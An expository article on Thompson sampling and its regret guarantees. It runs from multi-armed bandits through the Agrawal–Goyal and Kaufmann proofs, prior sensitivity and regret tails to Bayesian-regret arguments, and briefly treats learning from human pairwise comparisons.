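# Regret guarantees for Thompson sampling, from bandits and Bayesian optimisation to learning from human feedback

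## What are Thompson sampling and regret?

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are uncertain. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what the payoffs might be, draws one possibility from it at random, and chooses the option that would be best if that possibility were true. It then updates the distribution with the outcome and repeats. Researchers evaluate such methods by their regret, which is the reward lost compared with knowing the best option from the start. Most theorems about regret concern learners that observe a numerical payoff after every choice, but when developers train a language model on human judgements, the learner usually observes only which output people chose from each pair.

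### The bandit problem

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after an old slang term for a slot machine. A learner faces $K$ actions, or arms. In each of $T$ rounds (the horizon), it picks one arm $a_t$ and receives a noisy reward with expected value $f(a_t)$, where the reward function $f$ is unknown. Because of the noise, a good arm can give low rewards several times in a row. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked.

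These two features create a conflict. Playing the arm with the best record gives the most reward now (exploitation), while playing an arm that has rarely been tried gives information that is useful only if enough rounds remain to act on it (exploration). Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate the problem with banner advertisements, where each arm is an ad, a click is a reward of 1, and $f$ is each ad's click rate. In a clinical trial, the arms are treatments, and each exploratory play determines which treatment a patient receives.

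### Thompson's rule

Thompson sampling comes from William R. Thompson of Yale, who was studying how to assign subjects to rival treatments using small samples. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out the probability that one treatment is better than another given the results so far. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the rule he based on it: if that probability is $P$, give the treatment to a share $P$ of the subjects, instead of treating both alike up to some point and then dropping one. He chose this share because it equalises the risks of wrongly using the first treatment and wrongly using the second; both are $P(1-P)$. This does not prove that the rule learns quickly, and Thompson's evidence for that came from simulations with ball bearings shuffled in a cardboard box. In two runs of 100 trials, with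 failure rates of 3/4 and 1/4, the worse treatment received 3 and 4 of the trials; with rates of 3/4 and 1/2, it received 23 and 14. Academic researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, though several people rediscovered it, until two articles on its strong practical performance revived interest around 2011.

For rewards that are either success or failure, the modern version needs only two counters per arm. The learner starts with a uniform prior on each arm's success probability, which is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. A Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution lives on the interval from 0 to 1, has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and narrows as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. After $S_a$ successes and $F_a$ failures on arm $a$, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into Beta($S_a+1$, $F_a+1$). Each round then has three steps:

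1. For every arm $a$, draw a number $\theta_a$ from Beta($S_a+1$, $F_a+1$).
2. Play the arm with the largest draw.
3. Add 1 to that arm's $S_a$ if the play succeeded, or to its $F_a$ if it failed.

Russo and colleagues stress that the draw is a plausible success rate, not a guess at the next outcome. The learner therefore picks each arm with exactly the posterior probability that the arm is best. For two arms, this is Thompson's 1935 rule.

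Take a round in which arm A has 3 successes and 1 failure and arm B is untried. A's posterior is Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3, and B's is still uniform. A uniform draw exceeds any given value $x$ with probability $1-x$, so B's draw beats A's with probability

$$\Pr(\theta_B > \theta_A) = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\theta_A] = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Thompson's box gives the same figure. It would hold five white balls for A (its four trials plus one) and one black ball for B. A would win if at least two white balls were drawn before the black one, so B would win if the black ball came first or second out of six, which has probability 2/6. If the learner does try B, a success raises the chance of choosing B in the next round from 1/3 to 11/21, and a failure lowers it to 1/7.

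A greedy rule, which always plays the arm with the highest posterior mean, compares 2/3 with 1/2 and plays A. It keeps playing A while A's mean stays above 1/2, which with a uniform prior means while A's successes outnumber its failures. If A's true success rate is 0.6 and ties go to A, the chance that A's failures ever overtake its successes from here is $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the greedy rule never tries B, even if B succeeds nine times in ten. Thompson sampling cannot get stuck on A in this way, because B's posterior stays uniform until the algorithm plays B, so each further round gives B a substantial chance of being played.

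Adding some random exploration to the greedy rule helps, but it wastes plays. Russo and colleagues describe a learner that has played two arms a thousand times each and estimates their success rates at 0.6 and 0.4. It has played a third arm only a few times and estimates its rate at about 0.4 too. Uniform random exploration tests the second arm as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Russo and colleagues also simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, using ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. The greedy rule sometimes settled permanently on a worse arm, while Thompson sampling was playing the best arm by the end of the great majority of runs.

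Thompson sampling does not require Beta distributions or separate arms. In general, the learner starts with a prior over whole reward functions, draws one function $\tilde f$ from the current posterior, and plays the action that maximises $\tilde f$. Playing one action can then give information about others, as it does when rewards are linear in known features or when the prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions.

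The standard comparison is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which calculates the highest plausible expected reward for each arm and plays the arm with the highest such limit. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the limit is the arm's average reward so far plus $\sqrt{2\ln T/n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has played the arm. The method therefore favours arms that have high average rewards or have been played few times.

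### Cumulative and simple regret

Let $a^*$ be the best action under $f$. The cumulative regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T(f) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f(a^*) - f(a_t)\big].$$

The formula uses expected rewards, so an unlucky payout on the best arm costs nothing. $R_T(f)$ is still random, since the choices depend on past noise and, for Thompson sampling, on the learner's own draws. Most theorems therefore bound its expectation $\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)]$. Write $\Delta_a = f(a^*) - f(a)$ for the gap of arm $a$ and $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the learner plays it. Then

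$$\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)] = \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

and the work of a proof for separate arms is mostly to count plays of the inferior ones. With success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a learner that plays the second arm 100 times and the third 50 times has a regret of $100 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 0.2 = 20$.

A learner that gives a fixed share of its rounds to an inferior arm has regret proportional to $T$. The usual minimum requirement is that regret be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per round, $\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)]/T$, tends to zero. If regret were at most $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, the average loss would be at most 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Sublinear regret does not imply that the gap of the action played in the last round vanishes, although Belomestny and colleagues infer that it does. A learner that deliberately played an arm with gap $\Delta$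 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would never stop making the mistake, but its regret would be only about $\Delta \log_2 T$.

Sometimes only the final recommendation matters, as when a company tests designs in a laboratory and ships one. The measure is then simple regret,

$$r_T(f) = f(a^*) - f(\hat a_T),$$

where $\hat a_T$ is the action that the learner recommends after $T$ rounds. Low cumulative regret leads to low simple regret: if the learner recommends one of its own $T$ past actions, picked uniformly at random, its expected simple regret is exactly $\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)]/T$. The converse fails. A learner that plays all arms equally often and then recommends the best performer will usually recommend well, having paid linear cumulative regret on the way.

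### Which reward function?

All of these quantities depend on $f$, which the learner does not know, so a guarantee has to cover many possible functions at once. The lecture notes *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* show why with a trivial strategy: always play arm 1. Its regret is zero on every problem where arm 1 is best and linear on all the others. Worst-case regret, which statisticians also call frequentist regret, takes the least favourable function in a stated class $\mathcal{C}$:

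$$\mathrm{WR}_T = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}[R_T(f)].$$

Bayesian regret instead averages over functions drawn from the prior $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R_T(f) \mid f]\,\big].$$

If the prior puts all its weight on functions in $\mathcal{C}$, a bound on worst-case regret is also a bound on Bayesian regret, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. A bound on Bayesian regret implies much less about worst-case regret. Because regret is never negative here, functions on which the expected regret is more than ten times the Bayesian regret have a combined prior probability of at most 10%. But the true function may be one of them, and the prior may describe the world poorly.

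Thompson sampling needs a prior to run, but its regret can be analysed with or without assuming that the prior is correct. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, treat the prior purely as part of the algorithm and bound the regret for fixed, unknown success rates. Other proofs make the much stronger assumption that $f$ is drawn from the learner's prior.

### Average and high-probability bounds

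A bound on expected regret also averages over the luck of a single run. A high-probability bound has a different form: for a chosen failure probability $\delta$,

$$\Pr\big(R_T(f) \le B_T(\delta)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A high-probability bound on regret is easy to turn into a bound on expected regret. Suppose regret is at most $B_T(\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If no gap exceeds 1, regret never exceeds $T$, so expected regret is at most $B_T(\delta) + \delta T$, and setting $\delta = 1/T$ makes the second term equal to 1. Bandit notes from the University of Washington use this step. Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker result. If expected regret is at most $B$, it follows only that regret stays below $B/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and for $\delta = 0.01$ that threshold is $100B$. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even a very good bound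 on the expected number of plays of the best arm does not generally keep the actual number close to it.

The difference matters for Thompson sampling in particular. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as theory allows, a group that includes Thompson sampling. For essentially all the continuous families of rewards they considered, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, up to values of $x$ that are a constant fraction of $T$. This result does not carry over automatically to success-or-failure rewards. Very large regret is most likely to arise when the best arm gives rewards below its average in its first few plays and the learner then seldom returns to it. Such losses barely affect the mean, because a loss of size $x$ with probability $1/x$ adds about 1 to it however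 large $x$ is. For this reason, Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, call expected regret a "coarse summary", and point to clinical trials, where one bad run may expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

*First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) gives an example that shows how far apart the two kinds of guarantee can be. Losses change over time, and regret compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. For the first $T/3$ rounds, arm 1 has a loss of 1 per round and arm 2 has none. After that, arm 1 has no loss, and a fair coin flip decides whether arm 2 has a loss of 1 in every remaining round or none. The learner knows this scheme but not the result of the flip. Each arm is equally likely to have the lower total loss, so Thompson sampling splits the first $T/3$ rounds about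 equally between them and loses about $T/6$. If arm 2 has no later losses, its total loss is zero and the learner's regret is about $T/6$, which is linear in $T$. If arm 2 does have later losses, the learner soon switches to arm 1 and finishes with about $T/6$ less loss than the best single arm. The average regret is therefore close to zero, although half of all runs have linear regret.

### Learning from comparisons

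Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a policy on a reward learned from people's judgements; for a language model, the policy is the rule that produces an answer to a prompt. Raters see two outputs, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each output a score, on the assumption that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

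$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(A) - f(B))}}.$$

Here $f$ is the utility behind the choices. If two options have equal utility, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A's utility is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Developers usually fit the scores by finding those that make the recorded choices most probable. In the last step, they train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

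In bandit terms the outputs are the actions, but nobody observes $f(A)$, even with noise. A rater's choice gives one bit of evidence about a difference in utility, and adding the same constant to every utility leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Thompson sampling is still easy to state. The learner holds a prior over $f$, updates it on the comparisons, draws a function and acts on it. Regret is also still well defined, because adding a constant does not change which output is best. The proofs do not carry over automatically, because they assume that the learner observes rewards and can sample from the posterior. The question is which guarantees still hold when the learner must infer rewards from comparisons.

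## How much regret does it incur when the arms are independent?

Researchers know the regret of Thompson sampling quite precisely when the learner observes rewards directly and no arm gives information about another. They compare it with two lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. The first is for a fixed set of arms as the horizon grows without limit, and the second is for the hardest set of arms at a fixed horizon. Below, we write $\mu_a$ for $f(a)$ and $\mu^*$ for the expected reward of the best arm.

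### What no algorithm can beat

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a learner has to keep going back to every inferior arm, and more often the more closely it resembles the best one. For success-or-failure rewards, the result that Kaufmann and colleagues set out to match is that, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and all large enough $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

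The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two success rates equals $p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big)$. It measures how fast evidence accumulates against a success rate of $q$ when the true rate is $p$. Multiplying each arm's lower bound on pulls by its gap and summing over arms gives a regret of at least $\sum_a \Delta_a \ln T / d(\mu_a,\mu^*)$, to leading order. The theorem covers only learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem in the class, which excludes strategies such as always playing arm 1.

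To see why, suppose a learner stops playing arm $a$ after $n$ plays. If arm $a$ had been slightly better than all the others, the same results would still have occurred with probability of about $e^{-n\,d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}$. If $n$ is only 90% of $\ln T/d(\mu_a,\mu^*)$, that probability is $T^{-0.9}$. The learner would then have abandoned the best arm and lost an amount proportional to $T$, so its expected regret would grow at least like $T^{0.1}$, which the condition of the theorem rules out.

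Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the horizon is 10,000. Then $d(0.5, 0.6) \approx 0.0204$ and $\ln T \approx 9.21$, so the leading term gives about 451 plays of the worse arm. Each play adds 0.1 to the expected regret, for a total of about 45. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of 500.

The figure of 45 is a leading term, which can be far from the actual number of plays at a given horizon. With rates of 0.51 and 0.5, the same formula gives 46,000 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds. The formula is informative only when $T$ is large compared with $1/\Delta^2$.

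For a fixed horizon the relevant limit is the worst-case, or minimax, lower bound, which is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Imagine $K$ arms that are identical except that one is better by $\sqrt{K/T}$. The learner can afford about $T/K$ plays per arm, and an average over $T/K$ plays has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{K/T}$, as large as the gap itself. It therefore cannot reliably find the best arm, and it loses about $\sqrt{K/T}$ in a constant share of $T$ rounds. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give an explicit constant: for some prior, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$, and worst-case regret can only be higher. (They also show that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret never exceeds $14\sqrt{KT}$, whatever the prior.)

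### How the upper bounds improved

For Thompson sampling itself, theorists had until 2011 proved only that regret grows more slowly than $T$. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first logarithmic bound. For two arms it is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)] = O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\Delta^3}\right).$$

They proved it for success-or-failure rewards and extended it to any rewards between 0 and 1. After receiving a reward of 0.7, for example, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, then records a success for heads and a failure for tails. The probability of recording a success equals the arm's expected reward, so the same proof applies. The bound has the right dependence on $T$ but grows too fast as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks. For $\Delta = 0.1$, the term $1/\Delta^3$ is 1,000 even before it is multiplied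 by the constant factor, and a learner that played the worse arm in all 10,000 rounds would have a regret of 1,000.

The following year, Kaufmann and colleagues closed the distance to Lai and Robbins. With a uniform prior on each success rate, they proved that for every $\epsilon > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)] \le (1+\epsilon)\sum_{a:\,\mu_a\ne\mu^*} \frac{\Delta_a(\ln T + \ln\ln T)}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)} + C(\epsilon,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K).$$

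As $T$ grows, the ratio of this bound to the Lai–Robbins term can be made arbitrarily close to 1. The constant $C$ depends on the success rates but not on $T$, and it can become very large when two arms have nearly equal success rates, so the theorem gives little information about the worst case.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) uses one argument to prove both a bound that again has the Lai–Robbins leading term and a worst-case bound of $O(\sqrt{KT\ln T})$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimax limit. At a finite horizon, the first bound is still much larger than its leading term. In the 0.6 and 0.5 example, the leading term is 45, but just one of the terms that do not grow with $T$ allows more than $24/0.1^2 = 2{,}400$ plays of the worse arm, which adds 240 to the regret bound. The standard bound for the UCB method is no tighter,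 since its leading term, $8\ln T/\Delta$, is 737 in this example, more than the regret of choosing at random.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2013) improved the worst-case regret bound to $O(\sqrt{KT\ln K})$ for a form of Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors. This form draws each arm's value from a normal distribution centred near the arm's average reward, with a variance roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the arm has been played. The paper also proved that this algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ on some problems, so the logarithmic factor cannot be removed from its worst-case bound.

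A rough calculation shows where $\ln K$ comes from. Once the learner has played each arm about $T/K$ times, a draw typically differs from the arm's average by about $\sqrt{K/T}$, but the highest of $K$ draws overshoots by about $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ times as much. If the best arm leads by less than that, some inferior arm's draw will often exceed the best arm's. When the lead is of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, each round spent on an inferior arm adds that much regret, and a good share of the $T$ rounds adds regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

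The remedy is to limit the lucky draws. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *MOTS*, cap each arm's draw at

$$\tau_a = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n_a}\ln^{+}\!\frac{T}{K n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $n_a$ the number of times the learner has played it, $\alpha$ a constant of at least 4, and $\ln^+$ the logarithm with negative values set to zero. A rarely played arm can still produce a high draw. After $T/K$ plays the cap comes down to the arm's own average. With this change the regret is $O(\sqrt{KT})$, plus the cost of playing every arm once, and the logarithm is gone. The basic version pays for this in the long run. Its draws have variance $1/(\rho n_a)$ for a fixed $\rho$ between 1/2 and 1, and its leading term is $1/\rho$ times the Lai–Robbins value. A second version, which replaces the normal distribution with a two-sided Rayleigh distribution, reaches both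 limits when rewards are normal with variance 1. The cap requires the learner to know $T$ in advance, and capped draws no longer come from an ordinary posterior, so the result does not show that Thompson's own rule attains $\sqrt{KT}$.

### Why the proofs work

Let arm 1 be the best arm and $a$ an inferior one. In their 2012 proof, Agrawal and Goyal choose two thresholds between the arms' means, $\mu_a < x < y < \mu_1$, and group the plays of arm $a$ by the error that led to them.

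In some rounds, arm $a$'s average reward is above $x$ by luck. The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of plays, so these rounds add only a constant to the count. In other rounds, the average is below $x$ but the draw is above $y$. The posterior narrows as results come in, and after $\ln T/d(x,y)$ plays the chance of such a high draw is about $1/T$ per round. These rounds therefore add at most $\ln T/d(x,y) + 1$ plays, which is the source of the logarithm in the bound.

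In the remaining rounds arm $a$'s average and draw are both unremarkable, and the learner plays $a$ only because the draw for the best arm was low as well. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything so far, that the best arm's draw exceeds $y$. Draws for different arms are independent. So whenever arm $a$ has the highest draw among the inferior arms, and that draw is below $y$, arm 1 beats it with probability at least $p$. It follows that

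$$\Pr(\text{play } a) \le \frac{1-p}{p}\,\Pr(\text{play } 1),$$

where both probabilities refer to rounds of this kind. The value of $p$ changes only when the learner plays arm 1. Between two plays of arm 1, then, the expected number of such plays of arm $a$ is at most $1/p - 1$, the average wait for an event of probability $p$.

The proof now depends on the average of $1/p$. If the best arm starts badly, $p$ can be tiny and the wait very long, so the proof must show that bad starts are rare enough to compensate. Suppose the best arm, with a success rate of 0.6, fails in each of its first ten plays, while the posterior of the other arm has settled at 0.5. The best arm's posterior is then Beta(1, 11), and its draw exceeds 0.5 with probability $0.5^{11} = 1/2048$, so the learner will wait about 2,000 rounds before trying it again. But ten straight failures have a probability of $0.4^{10}$,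 or about 1 in 9,500, so this case adds only about 0.2 rounds to the expected wait. For $j$ straight failures the contribution is about $2 \times 0.8^j$, which has a finite sum over $j$. Agrawal and Goyal do the same calculation for every possible record of the best arm and find that the average of $1/p$ exceeds 1 by an amount that falls exponentially once the learner has played the arm often enough.

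This part of the argument has no counterpart in the analysis of UCB. UCB favours arms it has played less, so once it has played an inferior arm enough times, it seldom plays that arm again, however few times it has played the best one. Agrawal and Goyal pointed out in 2011 that Thompson sampling lacks this guarantee. If the learner has never played the best arm, the draw for that arm is uniform and is lower than the draw for an arm with success rate $\mu_a$ with probability of about $\mu_a$. Kaufmann and colleagues handle this difficulty differently, by showing that for some exponent $b$ between 0 and 1 the learner has played the best arm more than $t^b$ times by round $t$, except with probabilities that have a finite sum over all rounds. The best arm's posterior is then narrow enough for the usual UCB-style argument.

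The regret bound depends on the choice of thresholds $x$ and $y$. With $x$ close to $\mu_a$ and $y$ close to $\mu_1$, $d(x,y)$ is close to $d(\mu_a,\mu_1)$, and the bound has the same leading term as that of Lai and Robbins. With thresholds one third and two thirds of the way from $\mu_a$ to $\mu_1$, the constants are worse but hold for all gaps at once, and each inferior arm adds at most a constant multiple of $\ln T/\Delta_a$ to the regret. Arms with gaps below $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$ then add at most $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ in total, since there are only $T$ rounds, and the arms with larger gaps add at most a constant multiple of the same amount.

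The independence of the draws is useful beyond this proof. *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2015) studies a learner that plays several arms per round, as a website does when it fills several advertising slots. Roughly speaking, a learner with logarithmic regret picks a given inferior arm in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, and $\sum 1/t$ is about $\ln T$. If the draws are independent, two inferior arms appear together with probability about $1/t^2$, which adds up to a constant. Komiyama and colleagues use this to show that playing the arms with the highest draws matches the lower bound for this problem too. They could not prove the same for a UCB method, whose scores are fixed by past rewards and may rise and fall together.

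### When the prior matters

For success-or-failure rewards, the choice between the usual "uninformative" priors makes no difference to the leading term. It makes a great difference when rewards are normal and the learner knows neither their means nor their variances. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, consider priors proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on small variances. Setting $\alpha = -1$ makes the prior uniform in the variance, $\alpha = 0$ gives what statisticians call the reference prior, and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the Jeffreys prior. The best possible leading term in this model is

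$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a \ln T}{\tfrac12\ln\!\big(1+\Delta_a^2/\sigma_a^2\big)}.$$

Thompson sampling attains it for every $\alpha < 0$, but not with the reference prior. With the Jeffreys prior, its expected regret grows at least as fast as some positive power of $T$, rather than logarithmically. Both negative results hold even in a two-armed problem where the learner knows everything about the inferior arm from the start.

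The trouble is again the average of $1/p$. Suppose the learner has played the best arm twice, and both rewards happened to be low and almost equal. Two nearly equal rewards suggest a tiny variance, so the posterior for the mean is narrow and sits in the wrong place. Let $S$ be the sum of squared deviations of the two rewards from their average. For small $s$, the density of $S$ is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$, and the chance of an optimistic draw is proportional to $s^{1/2+\alpha}$. The average wait therefore behaves like

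$$\int_0 s^{-1/2}\, s^{-(1/2+\alpha)}\,ds = \int_0 s^{-1-\alpha}\,ds,$$

which is finite near zero only if $\alpha < 0$. The horizon cuts the wait off at $T$ rounds, so at $\alpha = 0$ the integral contributes a multiple of $\ln T$, and at $\alpha = 1/2$ a multiple of $\sqrt T$.

The expected regret under the Jeffreys and reference priors is large because an enormous loss occurs with a small probability. In all other runs the learner does well. Honda and Takemura do not conclude that these priors are bad, and someone who cares about the typical run might reasonably keep them. But a prior that looks neutral can leave the learner far too confident after two observations, and the expected-regret guarantee then fails.

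### The price of exploring as little as possible

Even with a suitable prior, rare and very large losses remain. In the example of the ten failures, a wait of more than $x$ rounds requires about $\log_2 x$ failures in a row at the start. That has a probability of

$$0.4^{\log_2 x} = x^{-\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5} \approx x^{-1.32}.$$

Fan and Glynn prove that the example reflects a general pattern. For any algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins limit on success-or-failure rewards, the probability of more than $x$ plays of the second-best arm falls no faster than about $x^{-\kappa}$, with $\kappa = \ln(1-\mu_1)/\ln(1-\mu_2)$. When the success rates are 0.51 and 0.5, $\kappa$ is only 1.03. The comparison is on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the exponent but not the constant. It applies when $x$ lies between a small power of $T$ and a fraction of $T$. They also show that the exponent is exact for KL-UCB,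 a UCB method built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Normal rewards belong to the continuous families with a tail of about $1/x$, so their exponent is 1 however large the gap. This is because a normal reward can be arbitrarily low, and the lower the early rewards are, the less it matters which of the two means produced them. With success-or-failure rewards, the worst an arm can do is fail every time, and a run of failures is still somewhat stronger evidence against a success rate of 0.6 than against 0.5.

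Overrating an inferior arm is a much smaller danger than underrating the best one. The learner keeps playing an arm it overrates and collecting evidence about it, so an inferior arm looks best over most of the game only if its rewards are unusually high again and again. The best arm can look inferior for that long after only about $\ln T$ unlucky rewards, because the learner then stops playing it.

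These rare runs dominate any measure that penalises large losses. With normal rewards, Thompson sampling's regret ordinarily fluctuates by an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$, but its expected square grows at least roughly as fast as $T$. The standard deviation therefore grows at least roughly as fast as $\sqrt T$, while the mean grows as $\ln T$. The guarantee is also sensitive to the assumed noise. If the best arm's rewards vary more than KL-UCB's normal model assumes, bad starts become more common, and the expected regret can grow as a power of $T$ with an exponent close to 1.

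More exploration makes very large regret less likely. Fan and Glynn show that a UCB method that explores $1+b$ times as much has a tail exponent of at least $1+b$, but its expected regret is higher. Panda and Agrawal later extended the upper bounds on the tail beyond such one-parameter families, for instance to all rewards with a bounded range. For rewards with finitely many possible values, their bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. Panda and Agrawal's theorems, like Fan and Glynn's remedy, are about UCB methods.

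### A prior on the best arm alone

A variant from 2026 shows how theorists now use this analysis. In Wang (2026), *MINTS*, the learner has no prior over reward functions at all, only a prior over which arm is best. For each arm $j$, it finds the set of means that fits the data best among all those in which $j$ is the best arm. It then weights arm $j$ by its prior probability times the likelihood of that fit, and draws an arm in proportion to the weights. With two arms, a uniform prior and a noise variance of 1, suppose that arm 1 has the higher average. The ratio of arm 2's weight to arm 1's is then

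$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2)^2}{2(1/n_1+1/n_2)}\right).$$

If arm 1 has averaged 0.6 and arm 2 has averaged 0.5, the learner picks arm 2 with a probability of 44% after 100 plays of each arm and 8% after 1,000.

The expected regret of this method is at most a constant times the smaller of $\sum_a \ln T/\Delta_a$ and $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, plus the regret from first plays. Following Agrawal and Goyal, the proof sets thresholds at one third and two thirds of the gap and compares the probability of playing an inferior arm with that of playing the best one. Their ratio can be as large as $\exp\big(n_1(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)^2/(2c\sigma^2)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level that the algorithm assumes and $c$ is a constant below 1. If the true noise level is 1, the bound on the average of this exponential is finite only when $c\sigma^2 > 1$. So Wang has to let the algorithm assume slightly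 more noise than there is, so that the best arm can recover from a bad start.

The method is attractive because it can use facts about the arms that are awkward to write as a prior. Suppose the learner knows that expected reward rises and then falls along a line of arms, as it might for a range of doses. Specifying and sampling from a full posterior under such constraints can be difficult, but finding the best fit is a routine optimisation. Wang proves that under this constraint the long-run regret depends only on the two neighbours of the best arm. Without constraints, the regret matches the Lai–Robbins term for normal rewards. Both results hold with probability 1 as $T$ grows, but they do not cover the expected regret. Wang leaves matching results for the expectation under general constraints as an open problem.

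Wang also tested the method on 12 arms whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a best mean of 0.7, over 20,000 rounds and 100 runs. The Lai–Robbins term for this problem is about 590, and uniform random choice would lose 8,000. Regret for UCB, the new method and ordinary Thompson sampling mostly fell below the Lai–Robbins term, which is possible because the term limits regret only over long horizons. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best. When the algorithms could use the rise-and-fall shape, the corresponding term dropped to about 165, and the new method had the most consistent results. The three competing methods rely on a single estimate of which arm is best, and in some runs they settled on the wrong arm and lost reward for a long time before recovering.

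## Why are the guarantees so general when regret is averaged over the prior?

The proofs for independent arms rely on particular priors and on separate draws for each arm, and their hardest step is showing that the learner returns to the best arm after poor early rewards from it. Proofs for Bayesian regret need none of this because they assume that the reward function $f$ is drawn from the learner's own prior. One short identity then gives bounds for every prior, including priors under which a reward from one arm gives information about the others.

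### Probability matching

Thompson sampling picks each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. If $f$ comes from the prior, that probability is correct, in the sense that the arm is best in that proportion of the cases where the learner would see the same data. Given the data, the chosen arm $a_t$ and the best arm $a^*$ therefore have the same distribution, a property called probability matching. They are also independent given the data, because the learner's draw uses only the data.

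In the earlier example, the learner has seen 3 successes and 1 failure on arm A and has never tried arm B. Thompson sampling picks B with probability 1/3, which is also the probability that B is better, so it picks the wrong arm with probability $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$. A greedy learner would pick A and be wrong with probability 1/3. In general, if the arm most likely to be best is best with probability $p$, the greedy rule errs in a single round with probability $1-p$, and Thompson sampling errs with probability at most $1-p^2 = (1+p)(1-p)$, which is at most twice as large.

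Over many rounds the comparison is harder because different policies collect different data. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved that when the prior treats the arms as independent, the factor of 2 still holds, so Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy. The theorem doesn't account for the size of the mistakes, so bounding regret requires a separate argument.

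### Borrowing confidence bounds

Let $U_t(a)$ be any score that depends only on the arm $a$ and the data before round $t$. By probability matching, $\mathbb{E}[U_t(a_t)] = \mathbb{E}[U_t(a^*)]$. Adding one of these to the regret of round $t$ and subtracting the other changes nothing, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a^*) - f(a_t)] = \mathbb{E}[U_t(a_t) - f(a_t)] + \mathbb{E}[f(a^*) - U_t(a^*)].$$

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) uses this decomposition to turn existing proofs about UCB methods into proofs about Thompson sampling. Suppose $U_t$ is an upper confidence bound that lies above the true expected reward with high probability. Then $f(a^*) - U_t(a^*)$ is positive only when the bound fails, which is rare. The other term, $U_t(a_t) - f(a_t)$, is how much the bound overstates the expected reward of the arm just played, and it shrinks as the learner plays that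 arm more often.

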